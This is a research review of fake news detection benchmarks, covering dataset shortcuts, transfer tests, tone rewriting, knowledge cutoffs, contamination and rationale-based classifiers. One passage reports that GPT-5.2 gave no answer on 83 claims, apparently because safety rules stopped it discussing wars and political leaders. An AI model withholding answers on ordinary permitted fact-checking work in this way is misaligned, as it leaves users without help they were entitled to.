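Building a benchmark takes thousands of real and thousands of fake items, and the easiest way to get them is to collect each class in bulk from a different place. The two classes then differ in publisher, and often in topic and period, as well as in truth. GossipCop's E! Online stories are one example. A more extreme one is ISOT, a popular set of English news articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. Its 21,417 real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged.

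Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, measured how much this method of collection reveals the labels. Each article carries a subject tag, and the real articles use two tags that no fake article has, so a classifier given only the tag is right every time. The word "Reuters" in brackets appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Because the dataset contains thousands of duplicates, about 19% of the articles in an ordinary random test set also occur word for word in the training set.

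Removing all three giveaways barely lowered the score of a simple classifier that uses weighted word counts. Its F1 on the fake class fell from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 single words that mattered most to the classifier, and the F1 was still 0.926. The remaining signal is house style, which is spread over the whole vocabulary. Reuters articles use "said" and name the day of the week, while the fake ones contain phrases like "featured image" and "getty images". Learning these differences takes very little data (543 labelled articles gave an F1 of 0.933) and no knowledge of whether any story is true.

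### Predicting the label from forty words or a date

Thibault and colleagues have a test for shortcuts that works on most datasets. For words, it has four steps:

1. Find the 40 most frequent words in the dataset, leaving out words like "the" and "of".
2. Train a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, to predict the label from those 40 words alone.
3. Calculate its macro F1.
4. Compare that with the score of random guesses made in the same proportions as the real labels, which is about 0.5 for two classes.

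The date test replaces the words with a single number, either the days since the dataset's earliest item or, for tweets, the first three digits of the tweet's ID, which show roughly when someone posted it. Neither forest can check a fact, so a score far above 0.5 means the dataset contains a strong shortcut.

| | 40 commonest words | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.918 | 0.877 |
| BanFakeNews (Bangla news) | 0.918 | 0.983 |
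| TI-CNN | 0.891 | 0.781 |
| IFND | 0.822 | – |
| MM-COVID | 0.771 | – |
| TruthSeeker2023 | 0.668 | – |
| Twitter16 | 0.664 | 0.959 |
| Twitter15 | 0.622 | 0.856 |
| CT-FAN | 0.622 | – |
| CoAID | 0.609 | 0.483 |
| LIAR-New | 0.481 | 0.537 |
| LIAR | 0.395 | – |

Twelve of the 34 datasets failed the word test. Fewer datasets include dates, and BanFakeNews, Twitter16, ISOT and Twitter15 had the worst results on the date test.

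On some of these datasets, the shortcut alone beats a large language model. GPT-4, with no training and no web search, scored 0.665 on Twitter15, 0.558 on Twitter16 and 0.420 on IFND, while the better of the two forests scored 0.856, 0.959 and 0.822. A classifier that reads only the text doesn't see a tweet's ID, but it can infer the date from the events the tweet mentions. So a trained classifier could lead GPT-4 by up to 40 points on Twitter16 without being any better at judging rumours.

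In TruthSeeker2023, a large set of tweets labelled by crowd workers, politicians' names often predict the label. Of the tweets that mention Biden, 44 are true and 10,620 are false. All 2,584 tweets that mention Harris are false. Trump's name is a weaker cue, with 6,229 true tweets and 3,651 false ones. Words such as "pfizer" and "vaccines" appear only in false tweets, and "marijuana" and "wealth" only in true ones. A classifier trained on this data could learn to call almost any tweet about Biden false, whatever the tweet claims.

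LIAR passes the test. In the version that Thibault and colleagues used, 65% of the statements labelled true or false are true, so a detector that always answered "true" would have a macro F1 of 0.395. The forest scored exactly that, so the 40 most common words in LIAR carry practically no information about the label. This is consistent with neither trained nor prompted models being clearly better on LIAR.

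However, passing the test rules out cues only in the most common words, and RoBERTa's success on unjudgeable statements suggests that PolitiFact's data contain subtler ones. The test also didn't cover GossipCop or Weibo21. CT-FAN fails the test, yet prompted models beat trained classifiers on it, perhaps because its training set is too small for a classifier to learn to use the cues.

### When the source or topic changes

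Shortcuts don't hurt a classifier's score as long as the test items come from the same sources as the training items. The harm shows up in transfer, when a model is tested on data from a source, period or topic other than the one it was trained on.

Verma tried this within ISOT by training on Reuters's US political news and testing on its world news. The fake articles in the training and test sets also came from different sections of the dataset. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an F1 of 0.999 on the fake class with a random split. This fell to 0.259 on the new topics, because the model labelled about 77% of the Reuters world news as fake. The word-count classifier's F1 fell less, from 0.991 to 0.807.

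Some of this loss comes from the class balance, since only 12% of the new test articles were fake. When Verma restored the original mix by leaving out real articles, DistilBERT still scored only 0.689, compared with 0.943 for the word-count classifier. Repeating the training from four other random starting points gave similar results. DistilBERT, the more capable model, had fitted the shortcut more closely, but this did not show in its score of 0.9995 on validation articles, which came from the same topics as the training data.

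Verma also trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR. None matched the 56.4% accuracy of always answering "real". Without any training or tuning, GPT-4 reached at best 66.5% on the same 1,267 statements, with the ratings split the same way. A model trained to near-perfection on ISOT was at least ten points behind prompted GPT-4 on LIAR. The change of source is not the only possible reason for the drop, because the benchmarks also differ in format, with ISOT articles averaging 415 words and LIAR statements 18.

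Pelrine and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on LIAR's six ratings, grouped the ratings into three grades, and tested the model on the English articles of CT-FAN-22. RoBERTa scored a macro F1 of 0.268, and zero-shot GPT-4 scored 0.428. The best earlier system, trained on CT-FAN-22's own training articles, scored 0.339. On the German articles, for which no German training data existed, GPT-4 scored 0.387 with an English prompt, and the best earlier system scored 0.290.

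With the same 0-to-100 prompt, GPT-4 had trailed RoBERTa by about three points on LIAR, but it led by 16 on CT-FAN-22. The RoBERTa that Yu and colleagues trained on CT-FAN-22 itself scored even lower than the one trained on LIAR, at 0.230, so the dataset is hard for small classifiers wherever their training data come from. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that RoBERTa had learned only LIAR's quirks. It is better evidence that GPT-4 copes with unfamiliar data than that RoBERTa lost an advantage when tested on a new dataset.

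### Testing on later news

The usual protection against shortcuts is a chronological split, which trains a classifier on older items and tests it on the newest so that it cannot score well by remembering which events the fake stories were about. Hu and colleagues and *MANTIS* both used one, and Hu and colleagues also removed duplicates. BERT still beat every prompted model on GossipCop.

This is good evidence that the lead on GossipCop doesn't come from copies of the test items or from memorised events. It is only weak evidence that the lead doesn't come from recognising publishers, because a publisher's style hardly changes from one year to the next. Verma's study shows that a chronological split can reveal little. DistilBERT trained on older ISOT articles had an F1 of 0.992 on newer ones, even though the same kind of model's performance collapsed on new topics.

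RoBERTa-large trained on LIAR had an F1 of 0.641 on LIAR's own test set and 0.640 on LIAR-New, whose statements are mostly at least five years newer. Both sets come from the same fact-checker. The comparison is rough because the sets have very different shares of false statements, but there is no sign that the passage of time hurt performance.

To test for publisher cues on GossipCop, researchers would have to keep whole publishers out of the training data. A classifier trained without any E! Online stories, for example, couldn't learn to label them as real. Neither Hu and colleagues nor *MANTIS* reports such a test.

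### Articles paraphrased by a language model

Paraphrasing changes an article's wording but not its claims, so it can show whether a classifier depends on the wording. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten encoders on human-written real news and on fake news written partly by people and partly by ChatGPT. They had ChatGPT paraphrase real GossipCop articles. RoBERTa-large classified 81% of the original articles as real but only 24% of the paraphrased ones, and the other encoders classified between 31% and 58% as real.

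Every machine-written article in the training data was fake, so the encoders learned to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign of fake news. After paraphrased real news was added to the training set, RoBERTa-large recognised 91% of the paraphrased real articles, and the share of human-written fake articles it caught rose from 78% to 84%.

A follow-up, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023), varied the mix of human and machine text in the training data. When all the real training articles were paraphrased by ChatGPT and all the fake ones were written by people, RoBERTa-large caught only 4% of machine-written fakes. It had learned to treat machine style as a sign of real news, the reverse of the earlier shortcut. But when trained only on human-written articles, it did almost as well on machine-written news, both real and fake, as on human-written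 news.

That last result is the most relevant to the gap between prompted models and trained classifiers. GossipCop and Weibo21 were both complete before ChatGPT existed, so their labels can't reflect whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the text. What RoBERTa learned from GossipCop's human-written articles mostly still worked after ChatGPT reworded them, so it didn't depend on exact phrases. It may still have depended on topics or celebrities, which a paraphrase leaves in place. Neither study ran the same tests on a prompted model.

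### Rewritten tone

Two studies from 2026 tested both trained classifiers and prompted large language models on rewritten articles, and their results conflict. Both used balanced sets from FakeNewsNet, reserved the newest items for testing, and included RoBERTa and a prompted Llama 3.1 8B.

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had a language model rewrite real articles to sound negative and fake ones to sound positive, with an instruction not to change any facts. They chose these directions because earlier research had linked negative sentiment to fake news. *MANTIS* had GPT-5-mini rewrite fake articles in neutral language and real ones in stronger emotional language. The macro F1 scores before and after were:

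| | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| *Positive and negative swapped (Tahmasebi and colleagues)* | | |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.813 → 0.598 | 0.741 → 0.580 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.727 → 0.677 | 0.544 → 0.504 |
| *Fakes made neutral, real news made emotional (MANTIS)* | | |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.898 → 0.899 | 0.743 → 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.709 → 0.564 | 0.526 → 0.464 |

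When positive and negative sentiment were swapped, RoBERTa's lead over Llama on GossipCop shrank from 20 points to 8, and on PolitiFact RoBERTa went from leading to trailing by 8 points. In *MANTIS*, however, the lead grew on both datasets. The newest prompted model there, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fell from 0.804 to 0.584 on PolitiFact when the emotion changed, so changes of tone can still hurt a 2026 model's performance.

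Llama's response to tone probably explains the conflicting findings about it. Tahmasebi and colleagues found that Llama tends to take a neutral tone as a sign of real news and any strong emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, as a sign of fake news. On PolitiFact, it caught 22 of the fake articles in their original form. It missed 10 of those 22 when they were rewritten to be neutral, but only 4 when they were made positive and 2 when they were made negative. Swapping positive and negative tones mostly preserves Llama's cue because both classes stay emotional, whereas making fake news neutral and real news emotional makes the cue misleading.

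RoBERTa's results are harder to reconcile, since it lost 16 to 22 points in one study and at most one in the other. The quality of the rewriting may partly explain the difference. Tahmasebi and colleagues gave their model a two-sentence instruction, while *MANTIS* used a long one that required it to keep the main people, numbers and attributions and to copy direct quotations exactly. An expert who checked 30 of Tahmasebi and colleagues' rewritten articles found the facts intact in all ten neutral ones but in only seven of the ten negative ones, mostly because quotations had changed. Some of the "real" articles in that test may therefore have been inaccurate. But Llama lost only four or five points on the same articles, so flawed rewriting can't fully explain RoBERTa's larger drop.

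There is little evidence of a large loss on GossipCop. When Tahmasebi and colleagues made all the articles neutral, real and fake, a fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.704 on GossipCop and Llama scored 0.487. That 22-point lead is about as large as the usual lead on the original articles. In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite all the test articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness, one emotion at a time. SheepDog, a RoBERTa-based detector trained partly on restyled copies of each article, scored 0.759 on the original GossipCop articles and at least 0.745 on the rewritten ones. On PolitiFact, which has 90 test articles, its score fell from 0.887 to as low as 0.702.

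Trained detectors can fail badly on GossipCop. Even SheepDog, which was trained to ignore style, classified 93% of the real articles as fake in the neutral test and scored 0.396.

### Is the lead only an artefact?

A trained classifier's high score on ISOT or Twitter16 is mostly an artefact of how the data were collected. The evidence for this is weaker on GossipCop, where trained classifiers have their widest lead over prompted LLMs. That lead remained after duplicates were removed, after a chronological split and in most of the rewriting tests. These tests did not control for cues from the publisher, the topic or the people in the story, and any of these could still account for much of the lead.

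A cue can also be honest evidence. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that news agencies write neutrally because they try to be unbiased, and that fake news uses emotion to persuade. If so, an emotional tone is a fair reason to be more suspicious. How much more depends on how often the cue occurs in each class:

odds of fake after the cue = odds before × P(cue | fake) / P(cue | real).

Suppose 60% of the fake articles in a benchmark and 30% of the real ones are emotional, a ratio of 2. If an article has an even chance of being fake before its tone is considered, learning that it is emotional raises that chance to 67%. Emotional tone is a valid cue if the ratio stays above 1 outside the benchmark, and a shortcut otherwise.

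By this standard, ISOT's Reuters tag is a shortcut. The tag is missing from 99.96% of ISOT's fake articles and 0.79% of its real ones, a ratio of about 127. Elsewhere the ratio would be close to 1, because accurate articles from other news organisations lack the tag too. The word "said" is a mixed case. It may be a small but real sign of reliability, because careful reporters attribute statements to people, but it is also a habit of Reuters' style.

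The publisher is the hardest cue to classify. Thibault and colleagues note that experts rate the reliability of news sites similarly, so recognising an unreliable site is useful. They also warn that a site's stories vary in accuracy and that people tend to distrust good outlets they don't know. A classifier that has learned to recognise publishers would therefore accept a false story from E! Online and reject a true one from a small local paper.

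Prompted models also use style cues, as Llama's bias toward neutral prose shows. But a trained classifier has fitted its cues to the benchmark's sources, while a prompted model relies on general associations from its earlier training. The fitted cues should therefore work better on the benchmark, whether or not they are real signs of fake news.

None of these studies fully measures how much of the classifiers' lead remains on data from a different source. That would require testing both kinds of detector on a fake news benchmark where the classifier leads clearly, then testing the same two on a different source. The partial results vary widely. RoBERTa's small lead on LIAR disappeared on CT-FAN-22. When GossipCop was rewritten in a different tone, RoBERTa kept about 38% of its lead over Llama in one study and all of it in the other.

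*MANTIS* reports a harsher test, but gives no matching score for a model that wasn't fine-tuned. Its detector, a Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on GossipCop, scored 0.786 on GossipCop and 0.611 on a balanced set of Chinese posts from Weibo21, where guessing would score about 0.5. The language, the topics and the kind of text all changed at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

The closest test of how much of a trained classifier's lead carries over to another dataset comes from a related task, detecting biased sentences in news. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa beat a RoBERTa with no training on the task by 22 points on the dataset used for fine-tuning and by 16 points on a second dataset, so it kept about 73% of its lead. The share could well be lower for fake news, because researchers usually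 prompt much larger models and because bias is more visible in a sentence's wording than falsehood is.

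## Knowledge cutoffs and what a model remembers

A prompted model can also judge a story by what it remembers of the events, which a model as small as BERT can hardly do. That memory stops at the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. GPT-3.5's cutoff is September 2021 and GPT-4o's is October 2023. These dates don't fit the explanation that prompted models do worse than trained classifiers because their knowledge is out of date.

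### Familiar, obscure and new events

A model's knowledge can weaken before its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about time-sensitive facts from 2021 to 2025 and scored the answers from 0 to 2. One of Google's Gemma 3 models averaged 1.11 on the earliest period, 0.88 on the next, and 0.13 on the period after May 2024, for which it also refused 46% of the questions. The smaller Gemma 3 4B averaged only 0.36 even before its cutoff. A small model may therefore know very little about an event from well before its cutoff.

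So the date of a claim matters less than how likely the model is to remember such an event if it happened. Suppose a model remembers a true event of some kind with probability *m* and has no memory of invented events. If it remembers nothing about a story, then

odds of fake afterwards = odds before × 1 / (1 − m).

With invented values for *m* and even odds beforehand, the three cases look like this:

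| Event | m | Factor | Chance that the story is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered before the cutoff (a president resigns) | 0.95 | 20 | 95% |
| Thinly covered before the cutoff (Mara Voss marries her drummer) | 0.30 | 1.4 | 59% |
| After the cutoff | 0 | 1 | 50% |

A model's failure to remember a story is strong evidence that the story is fake in the first case, weak evidence in the second and no evidence in the third. A model that treats all three cases like the first will call a lot of true gossip fake. That would fit Lai's finding that models rejected real celebrity stories because they couldn't confirm them, even though the stories were years older than the models.

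### Scores before and after the cutoff

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, tested seven models on claims taken mostly from fact-checking websites and let them answer "Unknown". They compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025:

| | Macro F1, before 2024 | Macro F1, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.701 | 0.487 | 7.5% | 29.0% |
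| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.679 | 0.454 | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 0.686 | 0.516 | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.729 | 0.644 | 5.6% | 9.0% |

The correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the truth fell from 0.405 to −0.022, where 0 means random guessing. The correlation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models, fell less, from 0.471 to 0.291. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its recent release, which gave it more up-to-date knowledge.

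In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more accurate on claims made after their knowledge cutoffs. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 66.1% on claims from before its cutoff and 79.8% on later ones, and GPT-4o's rose from 72.6% to 80.5%. The researchers give three possible reasons: a claim made after the cutoff may concern an earlier event, developers may update a model after its official cutoff, and models may judge claims by their wording.

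*Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) supports the third reason with year-by-year results for detectors on two fact-checking websites. On 3,212 items from Snopes, which covers rumours of all kinds, GPT-4o was nearly perfect on older items and clearly worse on those from after its cutoff. On 9,244 political claims from PolitiFact, however, its scores kept rising past the cutoff.

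Chen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, which stores far less knowledge about the world, on PolitiFact claims. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is chance). RoBERTa reached 0.680 when trained on claims from 2015 and tested on 2016, and 0.765 when trained on 2022 and tested on 2023 and 2024. The later score is about the same as GPT-3.5's. Removing the speaker or the date, or paraphrasing the claim, didn't change GPT-4o's upward trend. They read examples and found that older false claims were often exaggerations that took research to refute, while recent ones were more sensational and so easier to spot without knowing the facts.

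Chen and colleagues also found that, without search, models did little better than chance at detecting fake stories about new events when the stories didn't sound fake. They took NBC News stories from the first half of March 2024, after every model's cutoff, and had GPT-4o introduce believable errors. One rewrite moved an Iranian election from Friday to Saturday and gave the earlier protests a false cause. Five large models had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.61 on the first round of rewrites, where 0.5 is chance. By the sixth round, with GPT-4o revising each fake to get past a detector, their AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.54.

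### Why the cutoff alone can't explain the gap

Outdated knowledge probably doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 trails BERT, because BERT dates from 2018 and its pretraining stopped years before GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 trailed BERT on Weibo21 and GossipCop, although every item in both datasets is older than GPT-3.5's cutoff. In *MANTIS*, a model from 2026 trailed BERT by more than 20 points on GossipCop stories that had been public for about eight years.

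Prompted models also do well on some claims that are newer than their training data. GPT-4 beat RoBERTa on the statements in LIAR-New, which PolitiFact checked after GPT-4's main training data ended in September 2021.

Gaps in memory could explain why prompted large models score lower than trained classifiers. A model asked whether a story is true relies on its memory of events and on how plausible the story sounds. A trained classifier only has to reproduce the labels, which it can do from wording, topic or publisher. Gaps in memory would therefore lower only the prompted model's score.

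Let *k* be the share of test items whose facts the prompted model remembers, *a* its accuracy on those, and *b* its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

k · a + (1 − k) · b.

If a model is 95% accurate on items whose facts it remembers and 50% accurate on the rest, it has to remember the facts behind 56% of the items to match a classifier that is 75% accurate. That might be easy with national politics and hard with celebrity weddings, which would fit the tie on LIAR and the wide gap on GossipCop. Hu and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5's factual reasoning was weak also fits this explanation. But nobody has measured the share of GossipCop stories a model remembers, for example by first asking it what it knows about each one.

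Two comparisons give indirect evidence on how much a knowledge cutoff matters. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on earlier events and tested it on later ones. Its accuracy dropped on the later events, so time affects trained classifiers too. It still reached 71.4% on Pheme, while Llama 3 8B got 53.5% and GPT-3.5 got 50.3% without examples. The later events happened years before either language model's cutoff, so they were new only to RoBERTa. Either the prompted models remembered little about these rumours or their memories didn't help.

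*A Comparative Study of Offline Models and Online LLMs* (Xu and Li, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 335 news items from 2023 and 2024 that were new to it. GPT-3.5 was 86.1% accurate, and two trained classifiers were 83.7% and 87.0% accurate. These similar scores are weak evidence of equal skill, because 280 of the items were fake and always answering "fake" would have been 83.6% accurate. The classifiers had also been trained on quite different material, one of them on Chinese posts in Weibo21. The study is too weak to show whether the gap between LLMs and trained classifiers grows after a knowledge cutoff.

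### When the test is in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, raises large models' scores on old benchmarks, so it can't explain why they trail trained classifiers. BERT's pretraining text can't include benchmarks that appeared after 2018, while a large model's training data may include the datasets, the fact-checks behind them and papers about both. If contamination adds *c* points to the prompted model's score and nothing to the classifier's, the gap on new items is *c* points wider than measured.

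Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, separate four levels of contamination and tested them by adding text to the training of small models. One test used LIAR2, a 2024 benchmark with the same six ratings as LIAR, on which random guessing gets about 17%. The model in this table has 500 million weights, and its developers had trained it on filtered web text:

| Text added to training | Accuracy on LIAR2 |
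|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| Papers on fake news detection and general news | 22.3% |
| Papers about LIAR and LIAR2 | 26.1% |
| LIAR2's items without labels | 30.2% |
| LIAR2's items with labels | 32.1% |

More than 40% of the total gain came from text that didn't mention the benchmark. The labels added only two points. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the same procedure raised the model's score from 28.7% to 92.1%, so PolitiFact's ratings seem unusually hard to learn this way. A larger model might memorize more of them.

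Xu and colleagues use models' answers to a set of test prompts to estimate a contamination risk of about 55% to 58% on LIAR2 for the large Qwen2.5 models. They suggest correcting a model's accuracy by multiplying it by one minus its risk. I would not take the corrected scores literally. The correction lowers the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights from 17.3% to 10.7%, well below random guessing. Xu and colleagues also say that a corrected score isn't the accuracy the model would have without contamination.

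Contamination is also hard to tell from ordinary knowledge. GPT-4o's near-perfect scores on old Snopes items could come from remembering the events or from remembering Snopes's verdicts. Only the first would help with a new rumour about the same people. Xu and Yan (2025) argue in *TripleFact* that memorised benchmarks have inflated fake news scores in general. Contamination may have helped GPT-4 tie with the encoders on LIAR, which has been public since 2017. But GPT-4 also led on LIAR-New, which it can hardly have memorised, so contamination is probably not the main source of its skill with political claims.

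### *LiveFact*: claims newer than the models

*LiveFact* avoids most contamination by using new events every month. The first edition covers November 2025, and GPT-5.2, the newest model it tested, has a cutoff of August 2025. The benchmark comes from the same group as *DCR*. Its construction has five steps:

1. A program collected the leading stories from the "World" section of Google News every day, which gave 737 events after filtering.
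2. For each event, the team gathered the titles, sources and dates of related web pages, 25,064 in all. They sorted these into three sets, containing everything published up to three days before the headline, up to the day itself, and up to three days after.
3. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a short background note for each event and 4,392 claims, of which 1,468 are real, 1,451 fake and 1,473 ambiguous.
4. The researchers reviewed every claim at least three times.
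5. Another model made a second copy of the benchmark with fictional names.

Ambiguous claims sound like news, but nobody can confirm them. One example is the claim that China delayed a spacecraft docking by 45 minutes to suit the evening news on state television.

The models were scored in two ways. In classification mode, the right answer is always the final one. In inference mode, it is "ambiguous" whenever the evidence so far doesn't settle the claim, which is the case for 3,698 of the 4,392 claims three days before the event. Accuracy in percent was:

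| | Classification, 3 days before | Classification, same day | Classification, 3 days after | Inference, 3 days before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8 | 72.3 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 |

Evidence from the day of the event adds 24 to 29 points, and three more days of evidence add at most about two. With same-day evidence, GPT-4o is only about four points behind GPT-5.2, even though its cutoff is two years before the events. Once a model has the headlines, its own memory matters much less. Qwen3-235B scored almost the same in a repeat with 4,222 claims from December 2025 (52% without evidence, 79% with same-day evidence and 81% with three more days).

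About half the answers were correct before the event had happened, compared with the third expected from random guessing among three labels. o4-mini produced each kind of claim from a different instruction, so the wording may reveal some of the labels. A trained classifier could exploit that, but *LiveFact* tested only language models, without BERT or RoBERTa for comparison, so it does not directly measure the gap. It also tests how well a model compares a claim with supplied headlines, whereas a GossipCop story is judged on its text.

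The copy with fictional names tests for memorisation, using a method from Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*. "Trump", for instance, becomes "Wannetta" in the claim, the background note and the evidence. A model that reasons from the evidence should give the same verdict. The memorisation score is

loss of performance × share of verdicts that change × 100,

with both quantities written as fractions. To check the method, the team deliberately contaminated three small models by fine-tuning them on the claims and their answers. With the latest evidence, the contaminated Qwen3 30B scored 99.9% in classification mode on the original benchmark and 84.8% on the renamed copy. The clean version scored 77.0% and 71.4%. Contamination raised the memorisation score from 0.08 to 5.18, and the other two models showed similar jumps.

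The contaminated model still beat the clean one by 13 points on the renamed copy, so changing names removes only part of the advantage from memorisation. The published figures for the clean models contain two errors. The clean Qwen3 30B reportedly changed only 1.5% of its verdicts but lost more than five points of accuracy, which is impossible. The original scores listed for Qwen3 4B are actually those of Qwen3 8B Base. With the correct scores, Qwen3 4B's average loss is 0.9 points instead of 6.6. Neither error undermines the main result, because contaminated models changed 34% to 46% of their verdicts. The team ran this check on only three small models, so it doesn't measure how much GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-235B relied on memory.

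### What guessing does to a verdict

When a model lacks the information to judge a story, it can answer "ambiguous" or guess. *LiveFact*'s inference mode shows how often models guess, because three days before an event the right answer to most claims is "ambiguous". The published accuracies imply that Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, got between 72% and 91% of those 3,698 claims wrong. The range was 21% to 40% for Qwen3-235B, from 2025, and 4% to 23% for GPT-5.2. These errors include refusals and unreadable answers, but most of Llama's were probably confident, unsupported verdicts of "real" or "fake".

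The 2025 claims in *RealFactBench* give a similar picture. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 71% of them, although its answers as a whole had no correlation with the truth. (If the scoring counted "Unknown" as an error, the verdicts it did give were somewhat better than that.)

Counting "I don't know" as an error favors models that guess, but in real use a wrong verdict can do more harm than no verdict. In Saju and colleagues' test, GPT-4o declined to judge 43% of the claims and was right on 73.3% of the rest. Llama 3.1 8B declined only 10% and was right on 63.8% of the rest. Across all the claims, Llama gave more correct verdicts (57% against 42%) but about twice as many wrong ones (32% against 15%).

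When models guess, they also tend to rate unusual true stories as implausible. Chen and colleagues asked models to rate the plausibility of the genuine NBC stories from 1 to 10. The average was 7.8, but some stories scored as low as 3.3. GPT-4o gave low ratings to reports on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign and to one about the White House answering a Sesame Street character's tweet on inflation. If a threshold turns such ratings into "real" and "fake" labels, unusual but true news is labelled fake. Web search largely removes the problem, and *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that models do well when given a curated database of fact-checks.

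Newer models can instead be too cautious. In *LiveFact*, the evidence available on the day of the event was enough to refute 1,390 fake claims. GPT-5.2 called 83.2% of them fake and only three real. It labelled 147 "ambiguous" and gave no answer to 83, apparently because safety rules stopped it from discussing wars and political leaders. On a benchmark with two labels, those 230 missing verdicts would lower its score.

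## From reasons to a verdict

When a prompted model reasons step by step, its explanation often reads well even when its verdict is wrong. Hu and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 performs worse than BERT because it selects and combines its reasons badly. If they are right, GPT-3.5's reasons should be sound, and selecting and combining them better should improve the verdicts.

### A thousand explanations

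The team took 500 items from each of Weibo21 and GossipCop and manually sorted GPT-3.5's step-by-step explanations by the kinds of argument they used. One explanation can contain several kinds, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of argument | Weibo21: share | Weibo21: macro F1 | GossipCop: share | GossipCop: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 65% | 0.706 | 71% | 0.653 |
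| Common sense | 71% | 0.698 | 60% | 0.680 |
| Facts from memory | 17% | 0.629 | 24% | 0.626 |
| Other | 4% | 0.649 | 8% | 0.704 |
| Whole test set | – | 0.677 | – | 0.666 |

Reasoning from style, GPT-3.5 correctly judged a post about maggots in cherries to be fake because it sounded urgent and seemed meant to spread panic. Reasoning from common sense, it also correctly labeled a post about an official with nine properties and six wives as fake because the story was hard to believe. But when it reasoned from facts, it accepted a false post about a new marriage age of 18, on the incorrect premise that Chinese law already allowed marriage at that age.

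GPT-3.5 scored lowest in both languages when it used factual arguments, apparently because it recalls facts incorrectly. This evidence is weak. Only about 85 Weibo21 items and 120 GossipCop items had such arguments, so each score has a sampling error of four or five points. GPT-3.5 also selected which items to argue from facts, and those items may be harder.

Hu and colleagues call the explanations reasonable and informative, but the table counts kinds of argument and doesn't measure their quality. "The tone is urgent" can be a correct observation and still be a poor reason to call a story fake.

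### Voting and the ideal chooser

The team then ran GPT-3.5 on the full test sets with prompts that each asked for only one kind of argument, leaving out factual arguments because of the errors. The style prompt scored 0.667 on Weibo21 and 0.611 on GossipCop, and the common-sense prompt scored 0.678 and 0.698. The general step-by-step prompt, which allowed every kind of argument, did not beat the common-sense prompt on either dataset and scored three points lower on GossipCop. This is the most direct evidence that GPT-3.5 gains nothing from combining its reasons.

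Next, the team combined the two single-perspective prompts with BERT in two ways. The majority vote uses the label that at least two of the three give. The oracle is an ideal chooser that picks the right answer whenever at least one of the three gives it. The last row of this table is calculated from BERT's published scores, as explained below.

| | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 0.753 | 0.765 |
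| Majority vote | 0.735 | 0.724 |
| Ideal chooser | 0.908 | 0.878 |
| Ideal chooser with BERT and two coin tosses | about 0.94 | about 0.94 |

The majority vote is worse than BERT alone because the two prompts can outvote it. If voters make independent errors, the best weight for one with accuracy *a* is

w = ln(a / (1 − a)).

A voter that is right 75% of the time gets a weight of 1.10, and one that is right 67% of the time gets 0.71. Two of the weaker voters should therefore overrule one stronger voter if they are independent. But if those two always gave the same answer, their combined weight should be only 0.71, and the stronger voter should win. The two prompts use the same model and the same text, so their errors probably overlap a good deal.

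The ideal chooser can't exist in practice, because it needs the right label to pick the correct detector. Its score is an upper bound for any method of choosing among these three answers. The score doesn't show that a real method could come close, or even that GPT-3.5's answers are useful.

An ideal chooser benefits from disagreement among its voters, whether or not they have any skill. If coin tosses replaced the two GPT-3.5 prompts, the chooser would fail only when BERT and both coins were wrong. That would remove three quarters of BERT's errors and raise macro F1 to about 0.94 on both datasets, a larger gain than the prompts gave.

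### ARG, a classifier that reads the reasons

Hu and colleagues built a chooser that could work in practice, a network called ARG (adaptive rationale guidance). It judges an item as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 writes two explanations of the item, one about its style and one about common sense.
2. One BERT turns the item into vectors, and a second BERT does the same for the explanations.
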